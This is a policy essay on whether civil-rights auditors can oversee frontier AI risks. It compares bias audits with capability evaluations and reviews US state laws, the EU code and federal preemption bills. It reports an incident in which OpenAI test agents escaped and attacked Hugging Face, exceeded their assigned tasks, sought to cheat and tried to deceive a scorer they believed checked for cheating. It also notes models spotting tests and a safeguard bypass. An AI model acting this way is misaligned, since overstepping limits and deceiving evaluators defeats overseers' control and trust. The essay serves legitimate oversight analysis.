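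In its letter of July 16, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for independent audits to detect unequal results in housing, jobs, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. It wanted individuals, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to be able to enforce the rules. It also asked for job training, because Black and Latino workers are more likely to hold jobs that AI could replace. The letter does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An auditor with only this mandate would have had no reason to look at OpenAI's test environment.

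Reading the letter as a response to the break-in would be unfair, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the same day as the letter and OpenAI did not admit its part until five days later. The letter was also about civil rights, so nobody would expect it to cover catastrophic risks. Still, it shows what the groups ask for first when they are free to choose, which gives some support to the claim that they care mainly about present harms.

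In the July 31 letter, Public Citizen and its co-signers called the break-in a "watershed moment in AI governance" and said voluntary commitments had reached their limit. They held OpenAI responsible, noting that it had chosen the objectives, designed the test and controlled the safeguards. This is close to what the 2023 skeptics wanted people to say, yet the Future of Life Institute, whose own letter had provoked those skeptics, signed the letter. So did Black Voters Matter Fund and Memphis Community Against Pollution, a local group from the city where xAI built Colossus 2. The letter links to the civil-rights letter of two weeks earlier, and its signers also want states to stay free to pass their own laws.

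In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers asked Trump to publish the testing framework. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Gold reported that CDT led the effort alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Without taking a position on how dangerous the models were, the signers asked how the government was checking them. Access to that kind of information is the first power that Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public-interest group.

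Twelve organizations signed more than one letter:

- **All three:** Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Citizen and Demand Progress, which signed under slightly different names.
- **July 16 and September 9:** CDT, Fight for the Future and the National Fair Housing Alliance.
- **July 31 and September 9:** the Alliance for Secure AI, Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network, Common Cause, the National Association of Voice Actors, Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project.

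Only three of the 30 organizations that signed the civil-rights letter also asked Congress to investigate the break-in, and six asked to see the testing framework. The Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee, LULAC, the National Urban League, Data & Society and Color Of Change signed only the civil-rights letter. The NAACP, the ACLU, AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League signed none of the three letters.

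A missing signature does not prove indifference. An organization may never have received the letter, may have disliked a sentence in it, or may have been raising its concerns elsewhere. AI Now has criticized OpenAI's engineering, and the NAACP was suing xAI over the summer. DAIR's absence from the July 31 letter is easier to explain, since the letter describes a model that planned an attack "autonomously," the kind of language the institute has objected to since 2023. A signature is also weak evidence of commitment, because signing takes little effort.

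The letters do show that the two camps can work together. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the Leadership Conference, Data & Society and CDT signed a letter in the spring asking Congress to protect workers from AI, including from surveillance and discrimination. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risks, added its name later. Conversely, the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, asked for a framework that mainly concerns hacking.

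### Who else would look

Even if civil-rights and AI ethics groups focused on present harms, others would still look for catastrophic risks. Developers test their own models, firms such as Apollo Research test models for them, and Britain and the United States both have government testing offices. Advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Control AI exist largely to press for more of this work.

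The federal government has also shown that it can act quickly when alarmed, without civil-rights groups having to ask. In June 2026 Trump invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release and ordered a classified process for testing their hacking abilities. Later that week, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the government imposed export controls on Fable and its more powerful counterpart, Mythos. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, including its own staff, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later, Kahn and Forlini reported.

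But none of these overseers was watching when the break-in happened. The OpenAI agents escaped during an internal test, and the company itself took a week to notice. Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, pointed out to Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation does not cover models while a company is using them internally. Outside investigators examined the incident only because OpenAI let them in afterward. An overseer who specialized in dangerous capabilities would not have helped without a right to see internal tests.

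Whether civil-rights groups would cause neglect of catastrophic risks therefore depends on whether they would join the existing overseers or replace one. If a developer could satisfy the law by letting a civil-rights group check for bias, it might cut back on the firms that test for dangerous capabilities. A law that required both checks would remove that option. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal is riskier because it gives the seat under each statute to a single group. If the group holding the seat under a frontier law cared mostly about hiring, nobody else outside the government and the industry would have a right to see the results of a biological test.

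## Can discrimination auditors examine dangerous capabilities?

A law can require an overseer to look for biological risk, but the overseer also has to know how. Some groups are willing to do this work but have not shown that they can. The National Fair Housing Alliance, for example, asked the White House to publish its framework for testing frontier models, but its own experience is in testing landlords, lenders and advertisers. The AI Now Institute is closer to having the expertise without the willingness. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, is a safety engineer who used to work at OpenAI, but the institute is skeptical of talk about extinction.

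### Two kinds of test

In a capability evaluation, testers push a model to its best performance to learn whether it can do a dangerous task. This differs from a discrimination audit in almost every practical respect:

| | Discrimination audit | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system treat some groups worse than others? | Can the model do a dangerous task, or help someone do it? |
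| Baseline | Similar people from another group | What people can do without the model |
| Access | Ordinary paid access, or records of real decisions | Often an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off |
| Effort to draw out best performance | Little, because the auditor wants to see normal use | A great deal, including special tools and many attempts |
| Expertise | Statistics, discrimination law, knowledge of the decision | Biology, chemistry or computer security |
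| What a negative result proves | The average gap is probably smaller than a known size | These testers, with these tools, did not get the model to succeed |

Discrimination audits and tests of dangerous capabilities can use similar baselines. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4 helped people answer questions about making a biological threat. The company recruited 100 biology experts and students, gave half of them the internet and GPT-4, and gave the rest only the internet. The two groups differed in one important respect, like two copies of a résumé with different names in a discrimination audit. With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students' scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that these gains were not statistically significant.

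Anyone who has run a résumé audit could question that conclusion. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had corrected for multiple comparisons, which reduces false alarms, even though missing a real effect would be worse. A false alarm might lead the company to take some unnecessary precautions, but if it missed a real effect, its model could help someone start an epidemic. A résumé auditor could not have written the questions or graded the answers, however. The experts also used a special version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions directly and that OpenAI does not sell to the public.

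Discrimination audits have no close equivalent to the effort to draw out a model's best performance. In 2024 Google's security researchers repeated a hacking test that Meta had published, but gave the models proper tools and room to reason and try again. The best score on one group of tasks rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Meta's result was accurate for its setup, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude from it that the models could not do those tasks. A determined attacker might build special tools to bring out a model's hidden abilities, but an employer rarely does this with a résumé screener.

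Negative results are even weaker evidence when models recognize the test, as some did in the audits for name bias. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### Why averages miss rare disasters

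A discrimination auditor looks for a difference between group averages, and a few hundred cases will usually reveal a large one. With 500 résumés in each group, a gap between shortlisting rates of 45% and 30% is nearly five standard errors, which chance alone would very rarely produce.

A sample of a few hundred requests can miss a rare failure. If a model's safeguards fail for one dangerous request in 2,000, a tester who sends 500 such requests will see no failure about 78% of the time.

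More testing helps, but slowly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is close to 3/*n*, which they call the rule of three:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
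|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer that reports no failures in 3,000 trials has not ruled out 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A thousand failures might be tolerable if each produced a rude joke, but not if each gave someone working instructions for a weapon.

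The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Someone who wants a dangerous answer will keep rephrasing the request. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a person who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Skilled attackers would do better because they learn from each refusal.

Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and nobody can wait that long to check a design. Engineers instead estimate how often each pump, valve and operator fails, then work out which combinations would cause an accident. If two safeguards each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, both should fail together once in a million, but only if the failures are independent. A flood that disables both would invalidate that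 estimate. Independence is hard to establish for AI because the program that checks a model's answers is often another language model, and the same trick may work on both.

### Which skills carry over

Much of the research on auditing AI is more about how audits are conducted than what they examine. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organizations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They recommended independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, reporting of real harms, involvement of the people most likely to be harmed, and evaluation of the auditors. These recommendations apply to tests for biological risk as much as to tests for bias.

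In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and three other researchers compared audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold companies to account. Much depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays and what the auditor may see. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested changes to the first two in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the firms that measured their pollution. Those firms often reported that emissions were just under the legal limit when they were above it. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution.

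Outside evaluators of frontier models work in conditions more like those before the Gujarat experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening Our Safety Ecosystem with External Testing* (2025), some outside organizations run their own tests, some review the company's methods, and some experts try out the models. They sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they plan to publish. It says that payment never depends on the results, which removes one of the incentives that corrupted the Gujarat audits. But the company still decides whom to invite. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to approve its report.

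Civil-rights groups have dealt with similar terms before. They saw Facebook choose its own auditors, and their researchers found that some New York employers had replaced old bias audits with new ones at the same web address. They would know to ask which version of a model was tested, whether the company removed anything from the evaluators' findings, and who will test the model again after an update. They could also compare a company's safety claims with the evidence it cites, as Marcus did with the GPT-4 study.

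Discrimination auditors' subject knowledge does not carry over to dangerous capabilities. A civil-rights lawyer may be unable to tell a correct answer about growing a virus from a plausible but useless one, so she would need a biologist to grade the answers. Publishing the test materials is also harder, because a good set of questions about weapons is itself dangerous, while fictitious résumés are safe to publish. Some tests need secure facilities. Anthropic, for example, had the federal agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons test whether its models revealed nuclear secrets, since few people outside the government are allowed to know those secrets.

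Large evaluations also need a lot of computing power. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth over six days when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied this for free. A civil-rights group would need a developer to do the same, or would have to pay for the computing power itself.

A discrimination auditor without specialists could check how a dangerous-capability evaluation was run and whether its conclusions follow, but could not run one. But a group can hire specialists, as AI Now did with Khlaaf.

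### Two readings of the Hugging Face break-in

In September 2026 Khlaaf gave a television interview about the break-in, published as PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The AI Now Institute quoted her main points. She blamed OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices and accountability that could have perfectly prevented this incident." She argued that describing the incident as machines going rogue attributes to the models an autonomy and intent they don't have, lets OpenAI avoid responsibility, and makes its products look extremely powerful.

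Other critics agreed about the engineering. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus said that security companies were "kind of laughing at OpenAI" over an elementary mistake. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, its research scientist Boyan Milanov told *The New York Times* in October that AI companies were responsible for failing to follow standard security protocols.

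METR had begun its own investigation in July, at OpenAI's invitation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine of the company's researchers and worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the results.

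Some of what METR found supports Khlaaf. An outage on July 4 led OpenAI to open a security investigation and pause several evaluations. OpenAI approved a restart on July 7, and the break-in followed within days. The test was also flawed. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. In *The fix isn't hard*, an op-ed in DT Next, a former OpenAI safety employee wrote that the company had failed to respond adequately to three separate warnings.

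Other findings are harder to fit into her account. Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway. They also put great effort into deceiving a scorer that they thought would check their work for cheating, although METR understood that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Better engineering might have contained these agents, but it would not explain why they behaved this way or show whether they would do it again where they were allowed to use the internet. Even if Khlaaf denies that the agents had intentions, she still needs to plan for components that work around obstacles. Her published remarks also do not justify the word "perfectly".

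METR could not settle the question either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, and what it planned to change. METR thought that OpenAI's filters for blocking hacking, which OpenAI had deliberately switched off for the test, would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but it was not allowed to assess this properly. It also could not ask whether the incident was part of a pattern, and it covered only events up to July 13, although agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported that independent researchers had since found more incidents, which they say the company knew about and kept quiet.

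The investigators acknowledged weaknesses in their methods. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors and was often biased toward the agents whose records it was reading. They could not test the internal model behind the other 95% or so because OpenAI had cut off access to it. To check how complete their evidence was, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. A discrimination auditor would recognize that step, since New York's bias audits often omitted the race or sex of some applicants.

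METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free computing power, but OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions and could remove any non-public information. METR wrote that it had disclosed any important removals. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some decisions about the wording. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent. Others thought the report was far better than having only the company's version.

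Khlaaf was free to criticize OpenAI because she didn't need its cooperation, but she had no private records to prove her case. METR had the records but not the right to ask about the engineering. A safety engineer with METR's access and no such limits could have answered both sets of questions. Common Dreams' *Urgency Is Real* describes a way to arrange this. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal agency modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand documents and testimony. The agency could bring in outside experts such as METR. METR has asked companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

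### AI Now's work on nuclear and military uses

Khlaaf's reading of the break-in follows from the institute's earlier work, which treats AI like other hazardous technologies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, one of AI Now's directors, starts from risk thresholds, the levels of risk a society will accept. Governments set these thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have replaced established safety methods with vague alternatives, which make it easier for armed forces to adopt unreliable systems. They want military AI to meet the same standards as other equipment that lives depend on.

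David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026 after working on safety transparency, reached a similar conclusion about AI companies generally. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he wants the industry to rely on experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. Robinson worries much more than Khlaaf does about losing control of AI, so people can want her methods without sharing her skepticism.

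*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Khlaaf, is about nuclear power itself. AI companies want new reactors to power their data centers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. Guerra and Khlaaf argued that this rush was weakening nuclear safety. They also criticized plans to have language models draft licensing documents, because engineers find hazards partly by writing those documents themselves. Testing models for dangerous abilities would not have uncovered this risk, which comes from the industry's demand for electricity and from people trusting a model with work it does badly.

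In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued that officials worried about models helping people build biological or nuclear weapons had paid too little attention to the AI that armed forces already used for surveillance and for choosing targets. They warned that personal data in commercial models could help an enemy carry out surveillance and choose targets, and proposed keeping military systems separate from those models. The Pentagon's use of Grok in attacks on Iran, which became public in the xAI case, has made their concern look well founded.

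Their description of the other weapons risks as "hypothetical" has held up less well. Bengio and colleagues noted that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This does not prove that anyone has built a weapon with a model's help, but it is a good reason to keep testing. AI Now's papers are based on engineering standards and public documents, so they can show that a company has chosen the wrong threshold, but not what a particular model can do. An overseer who used only these papers would miss a model that had become dangerously good at biology.

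Military targeting may suit discrimination auditors better than biology does, because its errors can be frequent enough to measure. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israeli intelligence staff had checked several hundred people whom a system called Lavender had marked as militants, and had found it wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, and Lavender was not known to run on a frontier model. A sample of several hundred is enough to detect an error rate that high, and an auditor could use the same records to compare errors by age, sex or ethnicity. Getting the records would be hard, because armed forces keep them secret.

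## Oversight limited to catastrophic risk leaves discrimination out

A frontier developer could pass every test for hacking and biological weapons and still sell a model that rates people lower for writing in African American English. An overseer would probably find that bias only if its instructions covered discrimination. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, the texts that set the agenda for frontier oversight mostly leave discrimination out.

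### What counts as a catastrophe under the state laws

California's SB 53 has a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but a disaster of that size is not enough. The full text, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, says that the harm has to come from a single incident in which the model did at least one of these things:

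- gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislators first based the RAISE Act on a different term, "critical harm." In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that replaced it with California's definition and thresholds, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, closely resembles the New York and California laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before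 the final vote, repeats California's definition almost word for word.

Suppose that thousands of employers screen applicants with the same frontier model, and that it wrongly rejects a million Black applicants, who each lose $5,000 in pay before they find other work. They lose $5 billion in total, five times the threshold, but none of the three laws would treat this as a catastrophe. The laws count only damage to or loss of property, and a job that someone never held is probably not their property. The million rejections would also not be a single incident, and rejecting a job applicant is not on the laws' list of qualifying model behavior.

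An earlier version of SB 53 counted damage to "rights in money or property," according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators dropped that phrase, which comes a little closer to covering lost pay, though they also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

Discrimination can kill many people and still not count as a catastrophic risk. If a hospital's software, built on a frontier model, sent Black patients home too early and 60 of them died, the death toll would be high enough. But the patients would die one at a time over months rather than in a single incident, and bad medical advice is not one of the listed acts. Discrimination could qualify only if it was also one of those acts, for example if an agent working without supervision stole more than $1 billion from a bank's Black customers. That would be a catastrophic risk because of the theft,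 regardless of the victims' race.

The sexualized images that Grok made are a harder case, because one company's product generated an estimated 3 million of them in eleven days, which is much closer to a single incident. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, while this was happening. But even if a court counted the victims' distress as serious injury, making the images is not one of the acts the law lists. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not cover the Pentagon's use of Grok for targeting unless that use was illegal.

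SB 53 gives civil-rights groups some useful information by requiring developers to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. If a report listed hiring as an intended use, a rejected job applicant's lawyer could cite it. However, the law's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety framework, so a company that lied about its bias tests might break consumer-protection law but would not violate SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk."

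Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In the earlier version of the bill, an auditor checks each year, starting in 2028, whether the company has met the act's requirements on catastrophic risk. An auditor who found evidence of bias would have no duty to report it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law also stops local governments from regulating AI. If that covers AI of every kind, Chicago can't pass a hiring law like New York City's, even though the Illinois act doesn't address hiring.

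The legislators seem to have drawn these limits deliberately. The law firm Fisher Phillips contrasted the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. In September 2026, the sponsors of all three laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, which asked the laboratories to agree on a slower pace of development. They wrote about rogue agents and catastrophe but did not mention discrimination, though they were responding to a summer of hacking incidents.

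### The White House accord and the June order

The accord that six companies signed on September 29 defines its scope more loosely than the state laws do. Its first layer asks each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats," and to make sure the models don't hack systems in unintended ways, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The words "areas like" leave the list open. The accord also says companies should make sure their technology behaves as intended, and a developer presumably doesn't intend its model to mark down Black applicants. A company could therefore add bias tests to its controls and have its external auditor check them.

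The accord does not require this, however. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will instead meet to agree on standards, so they will decide whether discrimination counts. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the terms included "police yourselves."

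President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is narrower. It directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities," and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Giving the government early access to those models is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. Its focus on cyber capabilities leaves out biological weapons as well as discrimination.

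The unpublished testing framework that followed may be somewhat broader. Reports suggest that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk." Officials could easily read "national-security risk" to include biology, but including biased hiring would be a stretch. The NSA also has no experience enforcing civil-rights law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned."

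The civilian testing center had already moved away from the subject of discrimination by March 2025, when Wired reported that new instructions for its research partners dropped "AI fairness" and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority.

### Britain's change of name and remit

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a remit that went beyond catastrophic risk. The government's plan for it included tests of societal impacts such as biased outputs and discrimination.

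On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, which oversees policing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias.

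Alongside catastrophic risks, the institute's remit still covered fraud and child sexual abuse, which people are already using AI to commit. These stayed within the remit because they are crimes, whereas an employer who discriminates in Britain usually commits a civil wrong. In 2026, a group would have had a good argument for asking the institute to examine Grok's images of children, but not for asking it to test résumé screening.

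### The European code

The EU's AI Act provides a stronger legal basis for addressing discrimination than any of the American texts. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The act defines these as risks specific to the models' high-impact capabilities that significantly affect the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example.

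Independent experts then wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Discrimination lost ground as the drafts went on:

| Version | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|
| First two drafts, November and December 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks, as large-scale discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a second list of risks that companies could choose to consider |
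| Final text, July 2025 | Not named among the four risks that companies must always assess, but risks to fundamental rights are one of five broad types they must consider |

A signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To find others, the company must consider the five broad types, identify risks that its model could pose, and decide which of them are systemic, so it could conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

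Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the act objected to the third draft, arguing that the act did not make considering risks to fundamental rights optional. The final text partly addressed their objection, since companies can no longer ignore this category of risk.

A reasonable legal argument supports the drafters' choice. A systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and bias is not. Gao and colleagues found the largest racial gap in a small model, so discrimination doesn't require a frontier model. But reach is also part of the definition, and a modest bias in a model that thousands of companies use can affect more people than a severe bias in one employer's software. The preamble's example also suggests that the legislators thought bias could qualify as a systemic risk.

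The code would have treated Grok differently than SB 53 does. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, but that chapter contains the duty to consider fundamental rights. The company would have had to consider whether mass production of sexual images of real women was a systemic risk, but could have decided it was not. Meta refused to sign any of the code.

### The bargain that civil-rights groups fear

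In the United States, a federal AI law limited to catastrophic risk could also weaken states' power to address discrimination. Under the doctrine of preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject entirely. Civil-rights groups fear a bargain in which developers accept a federal safety law that requires little more than they already do, and in return Congress takes away much of the states' power over AI, including power they could use against discrimination.

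Developers have shown interest in such a law. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint that proposed "reverse federalism," in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

Earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws offered the public much less in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers the dispute since then.

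Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, responded to the executive order by saying that automated systems had wrongly blocked countless people from housing, health care and jobs. In *The Leadership Conference Denounces Executive Order Blocking State and Local AI Laws*, she ruled out supporting a ban on local protections while there were "no federal safeguards to speak of." She might accept a ban if such safeguards existed, but she wanted the ones in the proposed AI Civil Rights Act, and a law about pathogens and rogue agents would not provide them. The NAACP (2025), in a joint statement with the Climate Justice Alliance, was more worried about data centers and said the order would help the industry escape state permitting laws.

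#### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

More than 130 organizations signed Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, asking Congress to reject the bill. They included AI Now, Data & Society, the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS, Al Sharpton's National Action Network, and many labor, children's and arts groups. The NAACP, the ACLU, the Leadership Conference and the Lawyers' Committee did not sign.

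The draft's supporters say that it is narrow because states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, just not how they develop it. The letter argues that this distinction would fail in practice:

1. A state forbids AI systems to deny loans on the basis of race.
2. The only reliable way to stop a model from doing something is to train it not to.
3. The company therefore argues that the state is regulating development, which the federal law forbids.
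4. The state's attorney general, who has a limited budget and faces years of litigation, decides not to bring the case.

The second step is too strong when applied to discrimination. A lender can often reduce a model's bias by changing its instructions, as Anthropic's researchers did, or can switch to another vendor. A court could easily decide that a rule about lending concerns how a model is used. The fourth step is more persuasive because the threat of a long lawsuit can deter a state even if the company would lose.

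Colorado offers some evidence that developers' lawsuits can weaken rules against AI discrimination. The state's 2024 law required developers of high-risk systems and the companies using them to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department intervened (Pillsbury, 2026). In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notice. But he had expressed reservations when he signed the original, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive.

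The letter's evidence of bias is Amazon's abandoned hiring tool and the patient-scoring software, neither of which was a frontier model. This weakens the letter's case less than it would weaken an argument for overseeing OpenAI, because a ban on state laws about AI development would also protect the companies that build hiring tools and medical software.

Opponents and reporters disagree about what the draft would do to the state frontier laws. The letter says proponents mainly presented the draft as a way to make those laws federal, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would not override them. The article also quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project as saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away civil-rights and consumer laws for nothing.

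#### The case for one national rule

Supporters argue that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules, and that the United States would lose ground if they had to. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that Trahan said the draft would address threats to security, safety and jobs "without smothering innovation."

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). That figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Matt Schruers, the group's president, made a better argument at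 a panel in December. He said states might define AI products differently, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

State frontier safety laws are not much of a patchwork yet, since California, New York and Illinois share one definition of catastrophic risk. The patchwork argument is stronger for discrimination law, where Colorado, Illinois and New York City have taken quite different approaches. But a federal law that overrode these rules without setting its own would give companies uniformity by leaving discrimination unregulated.

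#### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Obernolte said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on three subjects: disclosing risks, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. It would preserve state rules for the companies and people who use AI, as well as generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary civil-rights laws.

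This is a much smaller loss than the civil-rights groups feared in June. A state could still punish an employer for using a biased model. It might not be able to make OpenAI hire an independent auditor to test its model for bias, because that would be a new third-party auditing obligation. A court could also read the clause as covering only audits of catastrophic risk.

In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. This "floor preemption" is close to what the 130 organizations had asked for. But it could be hard to apply to discrimination, since a judge would have to decide whether a state's bias audit is "more protective" than a federal law that does not mention bias. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but neither addition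 concerns discrimination. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

### Does anyone else police discrimination?

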